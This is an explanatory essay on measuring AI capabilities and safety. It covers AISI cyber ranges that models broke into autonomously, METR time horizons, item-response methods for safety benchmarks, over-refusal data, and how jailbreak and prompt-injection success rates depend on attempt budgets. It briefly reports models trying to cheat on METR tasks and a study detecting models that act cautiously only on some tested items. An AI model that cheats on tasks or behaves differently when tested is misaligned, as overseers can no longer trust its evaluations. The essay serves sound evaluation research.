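Completion is a sensible main outcome, since a person who completes every step but the last has no virus. But a trial with nine completions cannot rule out a doubling of the rate, which would matter to anyone worried about misuse. Early progress may also be relevant to risk, because people with more than eight weeks might turn it into completion.

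The reply is stronger if one step blocks nearly everyone. To assemble DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents, and the AI models often gave them wrong sequences. Help with earlier steps matters little while that obstacle remains. But a later model that removed it could suddenly raise the completion rate, and the step-by-step results would have given some warning.

Task completion is also only an indirect measure of real danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the tasks separately and simplified the DNA assembly. They caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

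### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

A similar problem affects tests of whether AI models can hack. The UK AI Security Institute has had to keep building harder cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a security company's co-founder as saying that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

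The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

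A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they effectively started with a foothold in the network. If only the newer models had this advantage, it could explain part of their lead. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, attributes the error to a misconfigured router. A router is part of the network, not any one model's setup, so Sol probably had the same access, although neither article says so outright. If it did, the error made the range easier for all three models but does not explain the gap between them.

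The institute also cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. This is plausible because in the institute's earlier report on seven models, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose as the models used more computation, with no plateau in the range tested.

The attacks on the two ranges in that earlier report had 32 and 7 steps, so a model that failed could still show progress. Thesis9 and Faisal give only complete successes for Zero Energy, with their time and cost, and do not say how far Sol got. Partial credit is harder to define on this range because a network without a planted route has no set list of steps. The institute could still count milestones that any attack would need, such as gaining control of a first machine.

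The two Astra models also have the same success rate on the range, since both won every time, but they differ in speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

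The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was 100 points on Zero Energy but much smaller on easier tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the two on short, separate challenges. Astra succeeded in 100% of the network attack challenges and Sol in 94%. The scores were 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% in evasion.

Both kinds of result can be correct. Astra's perfect scores on the first two sets may hide how much better it is, while a long attack magnifies small differences in reliability because one failure at any step can end it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps in a row, and a model has the same chance of passing each step and gets no second try.

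| Chance of passing each step | Average steps passed before a failure or the end | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

Going from 80% to 90% doubles the average progress but barely changes the completion rate, so an evaluator who records only completions would see almost no improvement. Going from 95% to 99% raises the completion rate by more than 50 points. A model at 90% would have about a two-in-three chance of failing all 12 attempts, and a model at 99.9% would have about the same chance of completing all 12.

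Real agents can retry a failed step, which may make the jump even sharper. An agent that keeps trying will usually get past every obstacle it is able to overcome, so its result depends mainly on the hardest one. Because all 12 runs meet the same obstacles on the same network, they are repeated attempts at one item and give much more evidence about that network than about others.

This does not prove that progress was steady. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate on Zero Energy could be as high as 22%, while GPT-6.2 Astra's could be as low as 78%. Even then, the failure rate per step must have fallen about sixfold under the 32-step assumption. The institute also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the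 UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats the change as large. That may be right, but a pass-or-fail result on a single network cannot measure the size of the change.

The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step range, gave intermediate scores when models' abilities were closer to its difficulty. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6. For the next version of Zero Energy, the institute plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin with a foothold inside it. A model that can move through a network but can't break into it would then get credit for the second kind of attack.

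### Time horizons

A benchmark can also avoid depending on one level of difficulty by using tasks of many levels and reporting the level at which each model succeeds half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this with its time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured how long people with relevant expertise took to complete a range of tasks, then had AI models try them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them much faster than people do.

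To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ H − log₂ T)))

T is the time a person takes, H is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter model again, with log₂ T as the difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulty comes from human times instead of the models' results.

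Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The two lengths are four doublings apart, so the odds halve each time the task length doubles. They reach 1 to 1 at four hours, which is the model's horizon. The table compares this model with a second one whose horizon is twice as long.

| Human time | Model with a 4-hour horizon | Model with an 8-hour horizon |
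|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 11% |

The gap between the models is 3 points on the shortest tasks and 17 on the four-hour ones, but the second horizon is twice the first whichever row an evaluator looks at. The scale also has no fixed ceiling, as long as METR keeps adding longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results with a report on the newest public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and according to the update,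 some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

### How much the horizon depends on the tasks

A horizon can be measured well only if the test includes enough tasks near that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones as models improved. For a model near the top of the test's range, the scoring of a few long tasks can change the result enormously. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a wide interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks then had no data.

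The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis averaged only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. A bias that changes with task length could still distort the trend, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

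The mix of task types in a test can change which of two models has the longer horizon. Suppose that model A has a horizon of 16 hours on coding tasks and one hour on tasks that require judgment, and that model B's horizons are eight hours and four hours. Suppose also that the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as before. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds at every length, A's overall horizon is 4 hours and B's is 5.7. If three quarters of the tasks at every length are coding, A's is 9.2 hours and B's is 6.7.

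Some evidence suggests that horizons differ this much in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for internal work, which is messier than most benchmark tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from another capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

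METR's November update included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. This shows a weakness in the models, but if usefulness is the only score, every model gets zero and the task cannot show which is closest to succeeding.

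## Picking the most discriminating items from eight safety benchmarks

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to complete it. Evaluators can also estimate difficulty from models' results and use a formula to choose which items to keep. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this in August 2026 with eight safety benchmarks and 192 chat models ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters.

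AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse, Health-ORSC covers requests about health, and TruthfulQA covers popular falsehoods. The eight benchmarks have 5,255 items in total. The researchers gave each model every item once and scored the answer with the benchmark's own method. They then removed items that lacked valid scores and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

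### How the formula chooses items

The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark. This gave every item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and every AI model an ability. They then chose items by Fisher information, I = a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that an AI model passes the item. The table shows this information for three invented items.

| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Information at ability 0 | At ability 1 | At ability 2 |
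|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 2.25 |

A model with ability 0 passes item Y 11.9% of the time, so the information is 2² × 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.42. Item X provides less information, even though its difficulty matches the model's ability exactly, because Y discriminates twice as sharply and the formula squares discrimination. Item Z discriminates best of all but provides almost no information about this model, which would almost certainly fail it.

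A fixed test gives every model the same items, chosen to be informative across the whole range of abilities. An adaptive test chooses items for each model as it goes. It starts from a guess at the model's ability, gives the most informative item for that ability, updates the guess after the answer and repeats. If a model passed Y, the test would soon give it Z.

Hofmann and colleagues used the method outside safety, to track models during training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it gave steadier results than random sampling and better predicted models' ranks on a related test, with a fiftieth as many items. They also found that many items with low discrimination had wrong reference answers, so dropping them can remove errors.

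### What the short tests recover

To test their selections, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and used a short test to predict the full scores of the remaining quarter. They repeated this with 20 random splits. They also made the same predictions from random sets of items of the same size, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of items.

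About ten adaptively chosen items predicted full-benchmark scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. Since these benchmarks have between 296 and 1,318 items, the researchers report needing 97–99% fewer items, but ten random items would give the same reduction. The error of a random sample shrinks roughly with the square root of its size, so the adaptive test did about as well as 15 to 23 random items would. Its advantage fell to 4–21% with 25 items, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

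The ten adaptive items reproduced the models' full rankings with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. That is enough to tell a strict model from a lax one, but not to choose reliably between two close competitors. If a ranking of ten models is changed by swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on, every swapped pair is in the wrong order, but the correlation is still 0.94. In a long ranking, a correlation of 0.94 means that models are typically out of place by about a tenth of the length of the list, or four places among 40 models.

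*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks and measured how many items were needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 on ten models held out from calibration. The last column gives the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
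|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, which covers 314 narrow categories of risk, the saving is 99.9%, and careful selection clearly helps. On HarmBench, random items did at least as well as carefully selected ones. On SafetyBench, adaptive testing reached 0.82 with 3,000 items, while random selection passed 0.90 with about 556. Spagliardi and colleagues expected careful selection to help more on benchmarks where a few items discriminate much better than the rest, but this predicted the results only roughly.

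They also argue that ability estimates can separate models whose scores are all near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this spread is real, since a score of 95.7% means 43 failures in 1,000 prompts and a score of 99.9% means one. But putting the models on a new scale adds no data, and for a model with a single failure, the 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Its exact position near the top of the ability scale is therefore mostly guesswork.

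### Items that separate models by luck

Suppose an evaluator calibrates a test on six models using a pool of 500 items, and on each item three models pass and three fail at random. Three models can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so on about 25 items the three that pass will happen to be the three best models. Those items will seem to separate strong models from weak ones perfectly. An evaluator who keeps the most discriminating items will therefore keep these 25, even though they can't show whether a seventh model is strong or weak.

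Perfect separation by chance is rarer with more models, but it remains a problem on tests that most models pass. If the weakest model in the calibration is the only one to fail an item, the item separates the group perfectly. The fit then keeps improving as the discrimination rises toward infinity, so no finite value fits best.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this overfitting by randomly dividing their models into two halves and fitting the items separately to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their discrimination in the second. Averaged over ten such splits, the AdvBench items kept only 28% of their discrimination and the HarmBench items kept 38%.

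The loss of information is greater still, because information depends on the square of discrimination. If every item kept 28% of its discrimination, its peak information would be 8% of the value estimated from the first half of the models. If it kept 38%, the figure would be 14%.

The remedy is regularization, which fits the model under the assumption that extreme values are unlikely, so an item needs strong evidence to get a very high discrimination estimate. With regularization, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. By the same calculation, they would provide 46% and 58% of the expected information. That is far better than without regularization, but the chosen items would still separate new models less well than the old ones.

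The reported accuracy of the short tests already includes this loss, because the researchers used regularized fits and measured accuracy on held-out models. If an evaluator instead chooses items and reports the gaps between models from the same results, the gaps will look larger than they would on fresh items, much as a model looks worse on prompts chosen because it failed them.

Overfitting may also explain the result on SafetyBench, though Spagliardi and colleagues do not suggest this. After setting aside ten models for testing, they had 19 left from which to estimate two numbers for each of more than 11,000 items. They assumed when fitting that extreme values were unlikely, but 19 results give little information about how sharply any one item discriminates.

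### Whether the savings carry over to new models

Holding out models at random still makes prediction fairly easy, because the models used for calibration include some closely related to the held-out ones. Alibaba alone supplied 36 of the 192 models in the August study. Developers mostly want to test a new model that is better than its predecessors, and the performance of such a model is harder to predict.

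Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting a model's full score on a benchmark from 50 of its items. They used 19 benchmarks, mostly of general capability. In one experiment they held out models at random. In the other, they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

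| Method | Models held out at random | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Selected items with an IRT model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Selected items with an IRT model and weighted scores | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items with a statistical correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Every other method in the table beat the plain average when the new models resembled the old ones. For stronger models, only the corrected average did. Regression did worst because it was fitted to the relationship between weak models' results on a few items and their full scores, and that relationship changed for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues also found that the plain average beat every other method, even for similar models, when it used twice as many items. For a developer who can run 100 items instead of 50, drawing more at random is competitive.

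Both groups that applied IRT to safety benchmarks acknowledge this limit. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need their own calibration. Recalibrating the items requires running the full benchmarks on new models, which uses up some of the savings.

### Three traits behind eight scores

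Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also asked whether the eight benchmarks measure the same thing. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for a few underlying traits, called factors, that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and built a fixed 25-item test for each.

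| Factor | Benchmarks | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

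Careful selection improved the ranking most on truthfulness and hardly at all on contextual harm. In a blog post, the researchers describe the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations, since errors that small would normally leave the order of the models almost unchanged. If the errors are instead fractions of a full score, they are four to seven points, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

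The number of factors is uncertain. Some statistical criteria favored two, and the researchers regard only the existence of more than one as firmly established. The grouping also matches how the benchmarks score answers. The four in the first group use large language models as judges, the two in the second use other automatic scorers, and the two in the third look for set phrases. The factors may therefore partly reflect differences in scoring rather than in the models' behavior. The factor analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

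The factors an analysis finds also depend on which benchmarks it includes. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a similar tool from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning.

Some of the safety benchmarks mostly measured reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model that mixes up who did what can get it wrong without being prejudiced. On WMDP, which gives higher scores to models with less dangerous knowledge, models that reasoned better scored lower.

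Selecting items by discrimination cannot correct this kind of mismatch. The most discriminating questions on BBQ would be the ones that best separate good reasoners from poor ones, so a shorter BBQ could be an even purer test of reasoning. Ai2 reports that the most informative 10% of questions gave nearly the same results for the models' safety and reasoning as the full set. It tested this on the same benchmarks it had used to produce the estimates and on models released by March 2025, so the result may be less favorable for newer models. The plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on new questions.

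### OR-Bench-Hard and the trade-off in refusals

The first group in the August study includes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where a model passes an item by refusing, and OR-Bench-Hard, where it passes by answering. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often generally refuse harmless ones more often too.

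The choice of items therefore determines which behavior raises a combined "safety" score. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of the requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but answers only 40% of those on OR-Bench-Hard, while a more lenient model refuses 70% and answers 80%. Averaging the three benchmark scores puts the strict model ahead, 77 to 73. Pooling all the items puts the lenient model ahead, 76 to 60, because 64% of the items come from OR-Bench-Hard.

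Automatic selection could make this worse. Many IRT programs require every item's discrimination to be positive. In a single-ability fit to the pooled items, the items that models higher on the dominant trait fail more often would get discriminations near zero, and a program that keeps the most discriminating items would drop them. The resulting test would contain only one kind of request, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything or by refusing nothing, depending on which kind remained. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this by fitting each benchmark separately. They also found that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging the three scores raised the accuracy of the ranking recovered from 25 items from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed average is a coherent measure of strictness, but a high value is not necessarily good.

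OR-Bench-Hard was also built by selecting prompts that models failed on. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and had three other models check that the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts. The hard set contains about 1,000 of these that at least three large models from different families refused. The table compares refusal rates on the two sets.

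| Model | Helped select the hard set | Refused, full set | Refused, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | no | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | no | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | no | 16.5% | 87.4% |

On the full set, Claude 3 Opus refused about a quarter as many prompts as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on the hard set it refused many more. The Llama 2 models give a cleaner comparison because they belong to one family. The largest refused the fewest prompts on the full set and the most on the hard set, and it was the only one of the three used to select the hard prompts. Cui and colleagues suggest that how they built the hard set may explain the reversal among the Llama models. They scored the full set by looking for typical refusal phrases and the hard set with GPT-4,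 but on a sample of prompts the two methods differed by at most half a point for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Cui and colleagues describe the results on the hard subset as "amplified" and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Even the full set consists of prompts designed to provoke refusals, so neither rate shows how often models refuse everyday requests.

The trade-off between the two kinds of refusal exists even without this selection. Cui and colleagues also tested the models on 600 harmful requests. For the 20 models with results on all three sets, the published rates give a rank correlation of about 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing the harmless ones in the full set. The correlation is about 0.96 with the hard set, so choosing prompts that several models had refused strengthened a relationship that was already strong.

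### Items that every model fails

An item that every model fails or every model passes has no Fisher information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call both kinds useless, which is right for comparing models, but the two are very different for safety. If every model refuses a request for help with a weapon, there is nothing to fix, but if every model helps, the item may be the most important one in the benchmark.

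Removing such an item changes how safe the models look, but not their order or the difference in their number of failures. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, model A fails 30 of them, model B fails 25, and 20 of the failures are on items that every model fails. The failure rates are 3% and 2.5%. Without the 20 shared failures, they drop to about 1% and 0.5%, so both models look much safer and B looks twice as safe as A.

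A statistical adjustment can restore the full score, but only by assuming that new models behave like old ones on the missing items. If a developer fixes a weakness that all earlier models shared, a short test will not show the improvement. It will also miss a new failure on a request that every earlier model refused. The missed failure is more worrying, because the items that would reveal it were dropped for looking too easy.

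Items on which almost all models get the same result may also be dropped, because they usually provide very little information. *MemRiskBench* (2026) describes a simpler rule from earlier research on testing AI agents, which keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. This rule cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and preserved rankings with a correlation of about 0.94, but it discards every task that agents fail more than 70% of the time.

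*MemRiskBench* argues that a good ranking is not enough to find dangerous models. In its experiment, a subset that preserved the mix of risk types scored only 0.345 at detecting high-risk models. It also ranked the models rather poorly, with a correlation of 0.698, so the result does not show that a test can rank models well and still miss the dangerous ones. The arithmetic above is a stronger reason to expect that it can.

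Some items that every model fails are broken. The request may be harmless, or the scorer may count a proper refusal as a failure. Someone has to read these items to tell which are broken, and dropping them all automatically hides both real weaknesses and mistakes in the benchmark.

The unanimous items are few enough to keep. The August study removed at most 188 items for unanimous results before fitting. Running all of them along with the three 25-item tests would take at most 263 items, or 5% of the original suite. An evaluator could use the short tests to compare models and report the unanimous items separately, listing those that every model failed as known shared weaknesses and those that every model refused as requests that no model should start to accept.

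Easy items also help catch models that behave differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious, either on every item or on only some. They looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this method caught at least 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious on some items, but only 35% of those in which it was cautious on every item. Such patterns would be hard to detect with a test of items that a model passes about half the time, because no single answer would be surprising.

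Ai2 acknowledges that a developer could also use information estimates to weaken a test deliberately, by removing the most informative safety questions and leaving an evaluation that an unsafe model could pass. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) warns that someone could favor a particular model by adjusting a selection method's settings after seeing the results. It recommends that benchmark designers fix and publish those settings before any testing.

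## Jailbreak success rates and the number of attempts allowed

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a request that it would normally refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks, and models' resistance to them, by attack success rate (ASR). ASR is usually the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves, rather than the share of individual attempts that work, and many studies allow several attempts at each goal. Raising the number of attempts allowed, called the attempt budget, makes the test harder for the model even if every request stays the same.

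In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for meaningfully comparing two jailbreak success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition no matter how many patients it had. Second, the measurements must be valid, so the requests must really be harmful and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success) must be accurate. These conditions apply only to rates, so a red team looking for examples of failure can report a single one without meeting either condition.

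### One response against 392

The main example in the paper comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared a new jailbreak with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31. But the study collected 392 responses to each request for the new method, eight under each of 49 settings for generating text, and in effect counted a success if any of them worked. It collected only one response per request for the established method. A model with a 1% chance of complying with a request on each try has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries.

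The score of 0.89 still shows that, for most of the requests, someone willing to collect 392 responses could get an answer that the judge considered harmful, but not that the new method is more effective than its rival. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would give the rival 392 tries too, taken from the 500 intermediate versions it produced of each request.

They then reran the new method on the same 100 requests, collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the most extreme ones. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose much more as the settings made the model's answers more varied. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one.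 These changes roughly canceled out in the single-response average, while the small chances added up over 49 tries. On a smaller version of the model, the single-response success rate rose more clearly, so the settings sometimes increase success even with one attempt.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 published jailbreaks, allowing about 50 tries per request, with a baseline in which the plain request was sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31, the best jailbreak scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, using a setting that gives highly varied answers, the success rate was 0.83.

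The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable. The researchers expected the judges to agree in most cases but did not check. Even so, much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over the plain request could have come from having 50 tries instead of one.

### How success grows with attempts

Suppose an attack on a given request has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

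P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. A benchmark's attack success rate (ASR) is the average of this chance over all its requests, each with its own p. How p varies between requests therefore matters as much as its average.

Suppose model A has a 2% chance of complying with any given request on each attempt. For a tenth of the requests, model B has a 50% chance of complying on each attempt, and it never complies with the rest.

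| Attempts per request | Model A's ASR | Model B's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Model A looks safer with one attempt, but model B looks safer from six attempts on, and with 100 attempts the difference is very large. The ranking reverses only because more attempts are allowed. Model A has a slight weakness on every request, which repeated attempts can exploit, while model B has a severe weakness on a few requests and none on the others.

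This reversal is possible only because each model is more likely than the other to comply with some requests. If one model were more likely to comply with each request, it would have the higher ASR at every budget, because 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ rises with p.

The success rate for one attempt puts only loose limits on the rate for more attempts. If the average chance of success per attempt across requests is m, the attack success rate (ASR) after K independent attempts must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)ᴷ. It is lowest if each request either always succeeds or never does, and highest if all requests are equally vulnerable. A one-attempt rate of 5% could therefore become anything from 5% to 99% after 100 attempts.

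Results for Claude Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. Gray Swan tested the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The much lower measured rate at 100 attempts suggests that some of the attacker's goals are much harder to achieve than others.

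Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this variation to predict success at budgets too large to test. They assumed that the chances of success on different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets this gives

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

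Here n is the budget tested, N is the larger budget, and α is a number estimated from the results, which is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. For example, if 40% of requests have failed on all of their first 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will still have failed after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes every request will eventually succeed, so it would predict a slow rise even for model B, whose ASR has stopped rising.

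### Reversals between attack methods

Published tests show the same kind of reversal between attacks. Feng and colleagues found that one method was less successful than another against GPT-4.1-mini with a single attempt but more successful with 15. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods, allowing each the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for another, but after 100 calls the second method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that reported results for only one of these limits could present either method as more effective, depending on the limit used.

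*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which the ranking of two methods reversed when both had the same limit on responses per request. The first method scored 64% with up to 25 responses, and the second scored 32% with one. When both had up to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The first method also had to search differently to fit the lower limit, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The experiment used 50 requests, and the researchers did not repeat it to see how much the results vary.

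Allowing more attempts per request can also reduce the number of requests needed to tell two models apart. Suppose one model complies with each request 1% of the time and another 2% of the time. By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing them takes about 2,300 requests with one attempt each, but only 64 with 50 attempts each. Using 50 attempts requires about 40% more responses in total (3,200 per model instead of 2,300), but it leaves fewer requests for people to write and check, which they may have to do by hand. As the example of models A and B shows, allowing more attempts can also change which model scores better.

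### Which budget fits which threat

Allowing many attempts makes sense when one success is enough to do the damage. For example, someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking until the model gives them. For harms that grow with every bad answer, such as abusive messages, the success rate per attempt is more useful. If users sent 1,000 requests like those in the example, model A would produce about 20 harmful answers and model B about 50, even though model B is much better at withstanding a persistent attacker.

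Some attackers need an attack to work every time, for example because they are building it into an automated service. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability with a stricter rule that counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed. With two attempts, model A's rate would be 0.04% and model B's would be 2.5%. Under this rule, more attempts lower both rates instead of raising them, and model B looks less safe however many attempts are allowed.

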